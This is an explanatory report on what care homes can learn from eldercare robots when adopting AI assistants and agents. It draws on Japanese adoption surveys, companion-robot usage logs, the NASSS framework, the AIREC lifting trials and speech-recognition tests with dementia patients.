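# Lessons from eldercare robots for using AI agents in care work

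## Care work, eldercare robots and AI care assistants

Eldercare robots help older people with daily life or help their carers. They range from motorised suits that reduce the strain of lifting to a furry mechanical seal that responds to stroking. Care homes and public programmes have used them for about two decades, especially in Japan, where demand for care is outgrowing the workforce. Official projections show Japan needing 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than in 2022, according to the Association for Technical Aids' *Handouts for the Care Technology Manufacturers' Conference* (2026). In Mizokawa's *Survey on Staffing in Special Nursing Homes* (2026), 64% of the homes that responded were already short of staff.

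The same care homes are now starting to use AI assistants. An AI assistant is software built on a language model that converses, answers questions or drafts text. An AI agent can also act, for instance by changing a record, sending a message or booking a visit. Few homes have used either for long, so managers choosing an AI system have little direct experience to draw on. The history of eldercare robots is the nearest substitute. How much of that history applies depends on what care work involves and which parts of it robots and AI systems each affect.

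### A day and a night in a care home

Care workers do most of the hands-on work, helping residents wash, eat, move and use the toilet. Nurses have longer training and take charge of clinical tasks. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2012) measured what a day shift involves for care workers in *The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes*. An observer shadowed 38 care workers for 173 hours in 2010 and logged every activity on a handheld computer.

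Care workers spent 31% of their time on direct care, such as washing, dressing, toileting, feeding and moving residents, and another 18% on supporting tasks, such as making beds, clearing plates and fetching equipment. At one of the homes, they spent 29 minutes of an eight-hour shift moving people between beds and chairs, and 38 minutes setting up equipment such as slings and shower chairs. A lifting device that needs more preparation than a sling could therefore take more time overall, even if it lifts well.

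Care workers spent only 11 to 20 minutes a shift on records, compared with about two hours talking with residents and roughly another two to two and three-quarter hours talking with colleagues about residents. Much of this talk happened while they were doing something else, so a machine that took over the conversation would not free up those hours. More than two-thirds of activities lasted under a minute, and care workers switched activities about once a minute. The study is small and old, and digital records have spread since, so care workers may spend a larger share of their time on records today. The interruptions are harder to eliminate, because they come from residents needing things.

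Dementia makes care work slower and less predictable. Moving someone from bed to chair is easier if they lean forward and push up when asked, but a resident who can no longer follow the request may stiffen or resist. For *How do care home staff use non-pharmacological strategies to manage sleep disturbances*, Webster, Costafreda and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 care assistants and nurses in four London homes about residents with dementia. Their accounts show how care tasks affect one another. A man who wandered at night often turned out to need the toilet. Residents who slept through the day ate little, woke hungry, and so got used to eating at night. A nurse described a woman who could not say what she wanted, so staff had to guess why she was agitated. Notes and handovers matter more when residents cannot supply missing information themselves.

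At night, staff check on residents regularly, often every hour, and some homes put sensor mats on or beside the beds of people who are likely to fall or to walk into someone else's room. When a resident wakes, staff offer tea, a sandwich and company. One care assistant played golf with a man who would not sleep. Some residents do not realise it is night. One floor was meant to have a nurse and three carers, one of them assigned to a single resident. If a carer cancelled, the nurse had to fill in.

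Night checks do some harm. In *Sleep in Residential Aged Care* (2025), an analysis of evidence to Australia's Royal Commission on aged care, a resident described staff coming in at 11 p.m., after which sleep was impossible, and again in the early hours to restock the bathroom. *Sleep disturbance in people living with dementia or mild cognitive impairment* (2024), a research review, found that some homes made night checks without asking for consent, and that residents found them disruptive and worrying. A sensor that spares residents a visit is therefore appealing, provided that it doesn't wake anyone or miss anything important.

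### What Japan counts as a care robot

Much of the evidence on robots comes from Japanese surveys. The table therefore uses the categories from the *Survey on Productivity and Better Workplaces in Care* by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2026), with transfer aids split into worn and free-standing types.

| Category | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer aid, worn | Reduces the load on a care worker's body when moving someone between bed, wheelchair and toilet | HAL, a suit that picks up faint electrical signals at the skin and assists the wearer's movement |
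| Transfer aid, free-standing | Supplies some or all of the force for the same move | Hug, which raises a seated person to standing |
| Mobility aid | Helps an older person walk or stand up | A motorised walker that pushes uphill and brakes downhill |
| Toileting aid | Predicts or detects urination, helps with clothing, or handles waste | DFree, an ultrasound sensor that tracks the bladder |
| Monitoring device | Alerts staff when a person gets up, falls or may need help | HitomeQ, which analyses camera images |
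| Communication support | Comforts, entertains or talks with a person | PARO, the robotic seal |
| Bathing aid | Helps a person into, in and out of the bath | A powered bath seat |
| Care-work support | Collects and stores information for staff to use | Care-record software |
| Functional training | Helps staff assess, plan and run exercises | A mixed-reality trainer in development at Techrico |
| Meals and nutrition | Helps with the work around eating | A swallowing-support system in development at PLIMES |
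| Dementia support | Supports independence or individual care for people with cognitive decline | A device that prompts the next step of a daily routine |

The official definitions are stricter than the names suggest. Under the health ministry's *Definitions of the Priority Areas for Care Technology*, one carer must be able to operate a transfer aid alone from start to finish, and hanging lifts do not count. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes an official rule that a robot must sense, decide and take physical action, which excludes record software. In *Revision of the Priority Areas*, the health and economy ministries have since renamed their list from "robot technology" to "care technology", with the changes shaping policy from fiscal 2025. "Robot" figures from 2017 and "technology" figures from 2025 therefore cover different things,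 and software may account for much of any rise between them.

Four companion robots recur in the research and the news. PARO looks like a baby seal and has sensors under its fur. It moves and makes seal noises when someone strokes or speaks to it, but it does not talk. Pepper, which SoftBank unveiled in 2014, is a child-sized humanoid on wheels with a tablet on its chest. Some care homes have used it to lead exercises and games. Hyodol is a South Korean cloth doll that looks like a seven-year-old child. *Giving and Receiving Care with a Seven-Year-Old Grandchild* (Gu, 2026) reports that it gives medication reminders and holds simple conversations. ElliQ is a tabletop machine with a swivelling head that keeps an older person company at home.

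Japan's government has subsidised both the development and the purchase of eldercare robots. Two ministries chose priority areas in 2012 and began subsidising development in them in 2013. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) counts 128 supported projects, of which 35 reached practical use. The national Robot Strategy of 2015 aimed to raise the share of people who want to use robots in giving care from 60% to 80%, and to reduce the risk of back pain from lifting. That year some prefectures began subsidising purchases. By 2017, according to Eggleston and colleagues, they typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about US$1,000) a robot, first come, first served. The subsidy matters because the state fixes the price of publicly covered care, so a home cannot simply charge residents more for having a robot. The fiscal 2026 scheme set out by the Association for Technical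 Aids has higher caps, at 1 million yen for a transfer or bathing aid and 300,000 yen for most other devices, but also stricter conditions. Homes must submit an improvement plan, report the results and take outside advice or training.

### Three jobs for an AI system

Current AI is much better at the language tasks in care work than at the physical ones. Language models can hold open-ended conversations in many languages, turn speech into notes and summarise long records. As agents, they can work through long office tasks in other software with little supervision. They also make mistakes, which a busy reader can miss because the text is fluent. No product on general sale can take over washing, lifting and toileting a frail person. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes and could fall and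 injure someone with limited mobility.

*How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. It describes robots at Shenzhen Nursing Home that lead tai chi, play chess, deliver supplies and fold clothes, but none that lift or wash anyone. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, and one of the robots had arrived that morning, so part of the scene was a demonstration.

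That leaves three jobs an AI system can plausibly do: talking with the person, watching the person, and handling records and coordination for staff.

Hyodol, a talking companion doll, was in use in 185 South Korean local government areas by June 2026, according to Gu. The need for company is real. *AI companion dolls offer comfort to South Korea's ageing population* (Devadasan, 2026) discusses such dolls alongside the country's 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024. *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (Geo News, 2026) describes a 78-year-old woman in Yongin who lives alone with a childlike AI doll. The doll greets her when she comes home and sings to her, and she prefers it to people. This is either a success or a warning, depending on what the rest of her week looks like, and a news interview isn't enough to determine which.

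HitomeQ, from the electronics company Konica Minolta, monitors residents in their rooms using image analysis. In 2026 the economy ministry still presents it as a model of state-supported development. The software in such a system has to distinguish a fall from someone getting up or turning over. An error can send a care worker to the room unnecessarily or leave a fallen resident on the floor.

Records and coordination are at an earlier stage. In its labour-saving plan of June 2025, Japan's government promised trials of care-record software that uses AI. It already runs a network, the Care Plan Data Linkage System, through which the care managers who plan services for people receiving care at home exchange schedules and results with the companies that deliver those services. The system replaces paper, fax and retyping without needing AI, but an agent could one day act through a system like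 this. In the Australian timings, care workers spent at least five times as long telling each other about residents as they did on records, so an agent might help them more by improving handovers than by speeding up typing.

Real products combine companionship with other care tasks. Hyodol chats with its owner but also reminds them to take medicine, and an error in those reminders can lead to a missed or repeated dose. A buyer who judges it only as a companion will not test for such errors.

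### What may carry over from robots to software

A reasonable hypothesis is that findings about people and organisations will carry over from eldercare robots to AI software, but most findings about hardware will not. The research on robots would be a poor guide if care homes kept using AI assistants regardless of who chose them or how well they fitted into staff shifts.

The lesson that a tool must fit into the care routine seems the safest one to apply to AI agents. A care worker who changes task every minute has little time to log in, deal with a garbled transcript or recheck an alert. Software takes time away from care just as a robot does, and someone still has to learn to use it, check it and correct it.

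AI care assistants and eldercare robots also have the same users. A resident with dementia who gets a reminder at the wrong hour may do as the voice suggests or become frightened by it, and may be unable to tell anyone afterwards, whereas a healthy customer will usually notice the mistake.

The people who buy eldercare technology are also not the people who use it. When the health ministry asked facilities why they had installed monitoring devices, 51% cited a proposal from managers, 40% a subsidy and 34% a suggestion from front-line staff. Facilities could give several answers, but the questionnaire had no option for a request from a resident or family. The same people will probably buy AI subscriptions, so facilities could end up with products that impress managers but annoy night-shift staff.

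Much of the trouble with eldercare robots is physical, and software avoids many but not all of these problems. Stretch 4, the wheeled robot in the ABC News report, prompts a man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise, and spends much of the day at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom. A wearable transfer aid needs a cupboard, and someone to fetch it and strap it on. Record software needs neither, so a robot that failed because nobody had time to fetch it is little evidence of how an AI notetaker would do. Robot studies of back strain do not apply to software. But phones and tablets still need charging, buildings need wireless coverage (which Japan's current subsidies can pay for), and somebody has to clean and repair a talking doll.

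AI assistants also bring risks that most of the older robots did not. Stretch 4 asks its owner whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no, and a developer can review that script before anyone hears it. A language model composes its replies during the conversation, so a developer can't review them all in advance, and many questions in dementia care have no agreed answer. Staff in one of the London homes calmed a distressed man by telling him, at his wife's suggestion, that she was coming to take him home in the morning. An AI companion may have to respond to the same man at night with no colleague to ask, and its answer may differ from one night to the next.

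Suppliers can also change the product remotely. A motorised suit changes little in the months after a care home tests it, but a conversational system may be running on a new model by then, in which case the home tested a version that no longer exists.

The largest difference between AI agents and eldercare robots is that agents can act over a network. When PARO, a robotic seal, breaks down, one resident goes without it for an afternoon. An agent with access to care records could enter the same mistake for a whole floor before the shift ended, and the next team would work from those records. Robot trials offer almost no evidence about this kind of error, so the agents themselves will have to be tested for it.

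## Choosing a task: what gets used and what gets abandoned

A care home that wants to try an AI agent has to decide which job to give it first. Eldercare devices are a useful guide because homes have bought them for many jobs and kept some far more often than others. In the largest recent count, Japan's health ministry sent a questionnaire to 19,606 care services between September and November 2025 and received 6,875 replies. The services were of 22 types, from nursing homes to home-visit agencies. The ministry asked which devices each service had obtained, whether staff still used them and, if not, why.

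### What Japanese care services kept

In this table, uptake is the share of residential services that have obtained a device. Abandonment is the share of all adopting services, including home-visit and day services, that have stopped using it.

| Device | Uptake | Abandonment | Average year of first installation | Commonest reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-work support, such as record software | 56.4% | 0.3% (10 of 3,803) | 2018 | Staff refused to use it |
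| Monitoring device | 47.2% | 1.8% (49 of 2,769) | 2020 | The resident it was for had gone |
| Bathing aid | 26.2% | 2.7% (40 of 1,499) | 2016 | The resident it was for had gone |
| Transfer aid | 15.8% | 18.7% (169 of 903) | 2020 | The expected effect did not appear |
| Mobility aid | 4.4% | 11.8% (31 of 262) | 2019 | The resident it was for had gone |
| Communication support | 2.9% | 18.8% (36 of 191) | 2022 | The expected effect did not appear |
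| Toileting aid | 2.2% | 12.8% (20 of 156) | 2022 | The expected effect did not appear |

Services installed their first monitoring devices and first transfer aids at about the same time, but they have abandoned transfer aids ten times as often. They have abandoned communication devices as often as transfer aids, and in less time.

Monitoring is also spreading. In fiscal 2022, 30.0% of residential services had it, according to the ministry's summary. The same summary has care-work support rising from 10.2% to 56.4% over those years, but the category has probably widened. Otherwise, about four in five adopters would have installed their software in the last three years, but fewer than half of those who gave a date named a year after 2020. Nagasaki Prefecture's *Survey on the Introduction of Care Technology* (2025) also shows overall use rising. Of 494 residential and day services there, 75.3%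 used some care technology in 2024, up from 41.3% in fiscal 2021. Only about a third of services answered each survey, and enthusiasts may be more likely to reply.

The figure for transfer aids is weaker evidence about robots than it seems. The official definition excludes hanging lifts, but 61% of the services in this category reported having one. Another 21% had an assist suit, usually without a motor. Only 45 of the 903 adopters had a powered suit, and the ministry did not publish separate abandonment figures for suits and lifts.

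The ministry also oversampled facilities that receive extra payments for using technology. It left them out of the uptake figures but kept them in the abandonment figures, where they make up more than half of the monitoring adopters. These facilities may lose the payments if they switch off their sensors, so including them probably lowers the abandonment rate for monitoring. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all 49 services that gave up monitoring came from the rest of the sample, the abandonment rate there would be 3.9%.

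Homes may keep some systems simply because dropping them would be expensive. The average home with monitoring systems has 30 units, which cost it about 6.9 million yen. Nearly nine in ten services with care-work support systems have a package that covers records, information sharing and billing, so dropping it would disrupt the home's income. Low abandonment is therefore good evidence that a system has become part of the work, but weaker evidence that staff like it or that residents benefit.

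The survey can also miss partial abandonment, because a home that uses one assist suit out of five counts as a continuing user. In the previous week, 14% of services still using monitoring had run only some of their devices, as had 22% of the 126 services that answered for transfer and mobility aids. All the data are self-reported from a single point in time, and nobody recorded when a service stopped using its devices, so the percentages cannot be converted into yearly rates.

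### Why services buy, stop or never start

Frequency of use partly follows the same order. Of the services still using monitoring, 91% use it almost every day, compared with 82% for transfer and mobility aids (where only 126 services answered) and 64% for functional training. The ministry published no figure for communication devices.

Managers were the most common source of proposals for all four kinds of device with published figures, though they proposed slightly less than half of the purchases of bathing aids and functional training systems. Front-line staff helped propose 49% of purchases of transfer and mobility aids, about a third for monitoring and 21% for functional training. The ministry put this question only to services that still use their devices, so the high abandonment rate for transfer aids does not show that staff support fails to keep a device in use. The transfer aids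 that staff proposed may be the ones that services kept using.

Some devices never did what the buyer hoped, while others worked but no longer had a user. When the ministry asked adopters which of their aims they had achieved, 11.5% of those with communication devices and 6.9% of those with transfer aids said none, compared with 1.2% of those with monitoring devices. Of 30 services that explained why a transfer or mobility aid stood idle, 18 said that the resident it was for had gone, and only five said that staff refused to use it. A home can move a bed sensor to the next resident at risk of falling, but a walking aid that suits one person may soon go unused because residents decline, go into hospital and die.

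Services that had no care technology mostly said the reason was money. Of 1,292 such services, 67.9% cited the purchase cost and 48.8% the running cost, while 36.1% cited the training and reorganised work a device would require. Almost a third said it was hard to choose a technology that suited their problems. But 870 of these services had never applied for a subsidy, and when asked why, 49% of them said there was no technology they wanted.

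Some homes are also better prepared than others. Tosaka, Funada and Goto analysed three years of Japanese survey data on 4,688 residential providers, of which 26.7% had at least one care robot. Providers with information and communication equipment had about three times the odds of having a robot, after adjusting for characteristics such as the number of employees and their average age. The data can't show whether the equipment or the robots came first. Still, the first homes to buy AI agents will probably already have wireless coverage, digital records and somebody who can fix login problems, and homes without these should be cautious about following their example.

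### Use over time in private homes

Device logs can record how often a person picks up a companion robot, which a manager's questionnaire cannot measure. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed 64 older South Koreans' first 60 days with Hyodol, the talking doll, between 2017 and 2019. The doll recorded physical interaction, such as stroking and holding its hand, and use of content, such as quizzes and exercise routines.

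For 51 of the 64 people, interaction fell sharply within 21 days. The other 13 kept it up much better, holding the doll's hand about 27 times a day on average, compared with six times in the larger group. Interest in the content faded faster. In 49 people it dropped steeply after the first five days, and by day 41 it was very low even among the 15 heavier users.

Sustained use may have been rarer than these figures suggest. Yoo and colleagues started with 80 users but excluded those whose sensors failed or who did not complete the surveys. They also recruited only people aged 70 or over with no noticeable sight or hearing problems and no pets. The 13 steady users tended to be older women who spent more time alone, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so a buyer could not use them to predict who will keep using a doll. Survey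 ratings are not a reliable substitute for usage logs, since the 51 users whose interaction collapsed still rated the doll's functions 4.4 out of 5 on average.

These dolls ran fixed content, which a user can exhaust. A language model might hold people's interest for longer, and results from ElliQ, the tabletop companion, are somewhat encouraging. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of North American users who had registered more than nine months earlier on average and had used the robot for about seven months. ElliQ starts conversations several times a day, which annoyed some people but may have kept others using it.

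However, only 173 of the 278 people approached for the survey replied, and those who did not reply had used the robot on fewer days. The survey covered people with at least 30 days of use, and the paper does not report how many people stopped using the robot. Among those who replied, use ranged from 18% to 100% of the days since registration. Some of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) shows that a few people can live with such a device for a year and a half, but five cases are too few to estimate how many others would stop.

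### Why pendant alarms lasted and GPS trackers did not

The survey and the logs show which devices people drop, but little about why. In *Beyond Adoption*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) developed a framework for this question called NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). They reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British technology programmes for up to three years, with more than 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews.

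NASSS divides the difficulties of a programme into seven domains:

- the person's condition
- the technology
- its value to the supplier and the user
- the people who must adopt it, including staff and family
- the organisation
- the wider context, such as regulation and funding
- how all of these adapt to one another over time

Each domain can be simple, complicated (many parts, but predictable) or complex (unpredictable and hard to separate into parts). Complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement. Programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

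One of the six programmes gave GPS trackers to people with cognitive impairment who wandered outside the home. The social care organisation judged 11 people eligible, seven assented, and three were still using the tracker at the end of the 18-month study. Getting a location was easier than acting on it, because somebody had to know where each person usually walked, judge whether the current route was dangerous, and find a relative or care worker to go after them. Staff had to adjust the device and their own routines for every user. In NASSS terms, the condition, the adopters and the organisation were all complex. The group was small, though, and one or two people may have stopped because their health changed.

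Of the technologies in the study that patients or clients used directly, only pendant alarms had become widespread. A person in trouble presses a button worn around the neck or wrist, a call centre answers, and a relative or ambulance crew gets in with a key from a safe by the door. The people who wore the alarms were often just as frail as those using the other technologies, so a complex condition alone does not make a device fail. The alarms spread because the button was simple and the call centre, local care team and key safe were already in place.

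The alarms stayed in use even though they did not always bring help. Some people did not press the button because they did not want to trouble anyone, and others were not wearing the alarm when they fell. At one site, staff encouraged lonely people to press the button for a chat, which kept them from calling the emergency services.

A second pair of cases is closer to AI because it involves only software. Two organisations each built a tool to help families coordinate a relative's care. A small technology company designed one from an employee's experience, expected care organisations to hand it out, and at first planned no training or support. Greenhalgh and colleagues never found more than a handful of families using it. A carers' charity designed the other with families, advertised it to them and ran a helpdesk, and more than 1,000 families came to use it. These cases are fairly good evidence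 that problems of fit carry over from hardware to software, but the framework grew partly out of them, so they illustrate it rather than test it.

### Four questions for choosing a first task

Together, the survey, the logs and NASSS suggest a procedure in which a manager lists three or four candidate tasks and asks the same questions about each, preferably with someone who works nights.

1. **How often does the task come up, and for how many people?** A task that arises every shift for most residents gives staff practice and survives the loss of any one resident. A task that depends on one person's tastes or abilities may disappear with them.

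2. **Who gains, and who does the extra work?** If the manager gets a better report and care workers get more to type, they have good reason to stop. The person who has to start, check or correct the agent should also get something back from it.

3. **What does a mistake cost, and who would notice?** The device surveys are little help here, because they did not measure errors. An agent's first task should be one where a named person sees the result before it affects a resident, and can undo it.

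4. **Where does the task fit in a shift?** Among the services using transfer or mobility aids, 32% said that putting the device on takes too long and 38% complained of storage, preparation and checks. The equivalent for an AI agent would be logging in, waiting for a response and reading through a long draft.

The third question should work as a veto. A frequent task that staff would love to hand over is still a bad first choice if an unnoticed error could hurt someone. Among the remaining tasks, the first two questions identify the most useful one, and the fourth shows whether staff could do it on a busy morning.

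| Question | Record drafting | Night monitoring | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Several times a shift, for every resident | All night, for residents at risk | Often daily at first, then much less for most people |
| Who gains | Care workers who write the notes | Night staff, and residents who sleep undisturbed | The resident, if they enjoy it |
| Cost of a mistake | A false entry that later shifts rely on | A resident left on the floor, or a needless visit | Distress or bad advice that nobody else hears |
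| Fit with routine | Replaces typing at an existing step | Adds alerts that someone must answer | No fixed place in the shift |

**Record drafting** is the best first task of the three, provided that a person saves each draft and the agent does not yet have permission to change the record itself. The care worker who helped a resident eat lunch knows whether the resident finished it and can correct the note in seconds. Drafting records may save little time, because records took up only a small part of the shifts that Qian and colleagues timed. Drafting a handover summary from notes that staff have already checked may be more useful, but it is riskier because the reader may not have seen the events and cannot easily tell what the summary has left out.

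**Night monitoring** has an excellent retention record, but mostly with sensors that send an alert to a person. Having an agent decide which alerts deserve attention is a different task, and it fails the veto because a wrong decision could leave someone on the floor until morning. A home that already has sensors could instead ask an agent to list the night's alerts for the morning handover. Night staff would still get the original alerts, and a mistake in the list would be easier to find because the list could be checked against the log.

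**Companionship** is a poor first task for a whole home. Most users of the Hyodol doll lost interest within weeks, and staff usually cannot hear what a talking companion says in a private room. A companion may suit a particular person, especially someone who spends much of the day alone and wants to try it. Broadbent and colleagues concluded that ElliQ suited older adults who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active. A home should therefore decide who will use the companion before choosing a product, and should borrow or rent one before buying.

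For home-care agencies, the fourth question can rule out tasks that look easy in a building with wireless coverage. When the health ministry asked 1,664 home-visit services about obstacles to using technology in clients' homes, 60% said that some clients had no internet connection. Scheduling visits is another candidate, and staff can do it from the office. Of the home-visit services that had care-work support systems, 37% used a scheduling tool, though that includes ordinary software as well as AI. An agent could propose a timetable for a coordinator to approve.

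### How far early AI uptake fits

If the procedure is right, care services are likely to adopt AI for writing before they use it for riskier or less regular work. The ministry's survey partly supports this. In late 2025, 8.4% of all respondents had generative AI or similar tools, and the questionnaire's examples were software that writes up meetings and tools that standardise methods of care. Meeting notes do well on the four questions because attendees can check them and a mistake rarely affects a resident.

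This is a weak test because the ministry did not break the 8.4% down by task or ask whether anyone had stopped using the tools. The figure also includes the oversampled facilities, so uptake across the country is probably lower. For comparison, 2.9% of residential services had communication devices of any kind, but homes have had longer to buy these devices, and cost and subsidies differ.

The evidence on companions based on language models is even thinner. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes interviews with 17 older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about one such robot. Participants liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation. Better models may fix some of these problems, but the interviews suggest that open-ended speech alone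 will not prevent the loss of interest seen with Hyodol.

*Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* (Groeneveld, Dekkers and colleagues, 2025) reports NASSS-based interviews with 22 relatives, care staff and managers at two Dutch organisations in 2024. Only one organisation had piloted the systems, which learn a client's daily habits from sensors in the home and report changes, such as more trips to the bathroom. People at both organisations valued the reassurance but were unsure who was supposed to act on a notification. The same uncertainty made the GPS trackers so much work.

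Other complaints came only from the organisation that had used the systems. Its interviewees described too many notifications, the need for training, poor customer service and a risk of treating people for changes that did not matter. Groeneveld and colleagues did too few interviews to show how common such problems are, but the difference between the organisations is a good reason for a manager to speak to night staff at a home that already uses an AI system for the task, as well as to their own staff, before choosing.

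## Getting from a demonstration to daily use

Once a manager has chosen a task, suppliers will offer demonstrations. A demonstration shows that a system can do the task at least once, under conditions its developers picked. In daily use, the system also has to work when the resident is tired or in pain and nobody from the supplier is in the room. One recent care robot's developers published their test conditions in enough detail to show how far the robot still is from daily use in a care home.

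### What AIREC lifted

In November 2026, AIREC, a wheeled humanoid robot at Waseda University in Tokyo, picked up a patient dummy from a bed and put it in a wheelchair without help. Ifeng's *Care robot lifts an "old person" into a wheelchair unaided for the first time* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the project aims to have a robot changing nappies by 2030. The "old person" in the headline is the dummy, whose size and weight the report gives further down.

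For *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained the robot's controller by reinforcement learning. The controller tried out movements in a simulator and received a numerical reward for useful ones. Training produced competitive results in about an hour on one graphics card, but the robot's behavior depended heavily on the choice of reward. A simpler version, rewarded for bringing the body closer to the wheelchair, often threw the simulated person, and once carried them upside down by the ankles. The final version received the reward for transport only while the robot's hands and forearms stayed close to the body.

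The physical test was much easier than the task in a care home. The dummy was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, about as much as a three-year-old child. The researchers loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together. The bed and wheelchair had to be in exactly the same positions as in the simulation.

The robot also could not react to the dummy. In the simulator, the controller checked the body's position 30 times a second, and training with random shoves to the chest taught it to hold the person more tightly. On the real robot, the researchers replayed movements recorded from the simulation, at a third of the speed and without feedback. If the dummy had slipped, the robot would have continued the same motions unless a safety stop halted it. Some replays failed, but Miller and colleagues give no success rate. Safety stops were frequent while the robot lowered the dummy into the chair, because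 several joints were close to their limits.

AIREC is also too weak to lift most adults, since its maximum load is about 35 kg. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would take about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, and the motors are rated for 220. Their figure seems to assume that each arm bears the person's full weight, but even if the arms shared it equally, each shoulder would need about 250. Stronger motors exist, but nobody can yet guarantee that a learned controller won't do something dangerous when the person's position changes slightly, which is the harder problem to solve.

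A mannequin also cannot feel pain. In *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues used a related robot, Dry-AIREC, to turn mannequins and people from their backs onto their sides. The robot succeeded with all six mannequins. With seven volunteers aged from their 20s to their 60s, the researchers abandoned one of the three motions because some people reported pain. The other two still caused discomfort, for instance when the robot's fingers caught on a shoulder. Healthcare professionals who took part pointed out that patients who need frequent turning often have stiff joints or fragile skin, so the volunteers were probably an easier test than residents would be.

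### What became of RIBA and Robear

The Japanese research institute RIKEN had robots lifting people years earlier. Its *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009) introduced RIBA, which could move a person of up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair and back. RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011) presented a successor that could lift 80 kg from a futon on the floor. RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) presented a third robot, Robear, which weighed 140 kg, down from RIBA-II's 230 kg, and could retract its legs to get through doorways.

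These robots were stronger than AIREC but needed more help from a carer. According to Miller and colleagues, the carer had to do parts of the job, such as lifting the person's legs, and adjust the robot to each person's height. AIREC did the whole move alone, but with a dummy that weighed a quarter of what RIBA could lift.

RIKEN expected to bring RIBA to market "in the near future". Two years later, it acknowledged that functional limitations had prevented this, and said much the same about the prospects for RIBA-II. When it unveiled Robear in February 2015, no care facility was using a robot of this kind. RIKEN closed the research centre at the end of March, ending the project there. Three increasingly capable prototypes in six years had not been enough to get one into routine use. RIKEN gave no reason for ending the project, so it is unclear whether the main obstacle was cost, safety or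 something else.

### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstration usually removes the things that make care work difficult. This is reasonable, because developers first need to find out whether the basic method works. But before relying on the system, a buyer should test it with each difficulty put back. Most of these difficulties have an equivalent for AI assistants.

| What the demonstration leaves out | With a lifting robot | With an AI assistant |
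|---|---|---|
| Variation between people | A heavy resident, or one with a bent spine | Quiet, slurred or dialect speech |
| Refusal | A resident pulls away halfway through | A resident says no, changes their mind or agrees to everything |
| Pain | A hand presses on a sore shoulder | A resident in pain says only that they want to go home |
| Clutter | A walking frame blocks the wheelchair | The record lists a medicine that the doctor has stopped, or confuses two residents with the same surname |
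| Interruptions | Another resident calls for help during the lift | A television talks over the request, or a confused resident asks the same question ten times |
| Shift changes | The person who set up the robot goes home | A long conversation continues after the worker who began it has left |
| Poor connections | The robot loses contact with its controls | A message to the nurse does not arrive, and the resident thinks that it did |
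| Untrained staff | An agency worker has never used the straps | An agency worker does not know which answers to check |

The developers may also be doing more of the work than the audience realises. A columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) saw Pepper lead an exercise class in a Japanese care facility while a human handler did the same movements beside it. Similarly, a software supplier's employee might rephrase a question until the assistant responds correctly. A manager can test for this by asking the employee to leave the room and having a night worker use the assistant instead.

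Testing in a care facility helps, even with simple tasks. Kuai Technology's *Shaky hands and a kettle it could not lift* (2026), a second-hand report from China, describes the first on-site test of D1, a Japanese humanoid, at a Tokyo facility. D1 followed spoken commands and handed over objects but repeatedly failed to pour liquid from a glass jug because its arm shook.

A tester can turn the table into a set of test conversations. To test long conversations, the tester could mention at the start that a resident must have thickened drinks, talk about other things for half an hour and then ask the assistant to arrange a cup of tea. To test wrong records, the tester could put an out-of-date medicine list in a dummy file and check whether the assistant flags the conflict with a newer note. Because a language model's answers vary, one good answer is weak evidence. If an assistant gives a dangerous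 reply one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and five runs will miss it 59% of the time.

### How well speech recognition works for people with dementia

A talking assistant usually starts by turning speech into text, and this step is much less reliable for people with dementia. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. The researchers calculated the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

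The error rate averaged 0.32 for people with dementia, or roughly one error for every three words, compared with 0.14 for people with mild impairment and about 0.12 for people with normal cognition. People with dementia had the most trouble with commands that controlled devices, such as turning on a bedroom light. For reminders, their error rate was about the same as everyone else's.

These figures could be too high or too low for a care home. Cohn and colleagues used the small and medium versions of Whisper, which can run on a laptop. The medium version made fewer errors, particularly for people with dementia, and larger models may do better. But the participants read from a script, which is easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech, and the researchers excluded four people with severe impairment, some of whom could not read the commands in full.

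A larger model does not seem to remove the gap in accuracy between healthy and impaired speakers. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tests three speech recognisers, including a large version of Whisper, on German recordings. All three made more errors with mildly impaired speakers than with healthy ones, and the most with speakers who had dementia. They made the fewest errors when people read a story aloud or described a picture. Other tasks were harder because people hesitated, paused for a long time or gave fragmentary answers, as a resident asking for help at night is likely to do.

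Word error rates also count every word equally, although mishearing "not" or "two" could change what a resident receives, while mishearing "please" is harmless. A home should therefore count the requests whose meaning the assistant got wrong, and record errors in names, times, doses and negatives separately. Cohn and colleagues tested only the transcription. A home should also test the whole system, because a language model can sometimes work out a misheard word from context but may also give a fluent answer to the wrong question.

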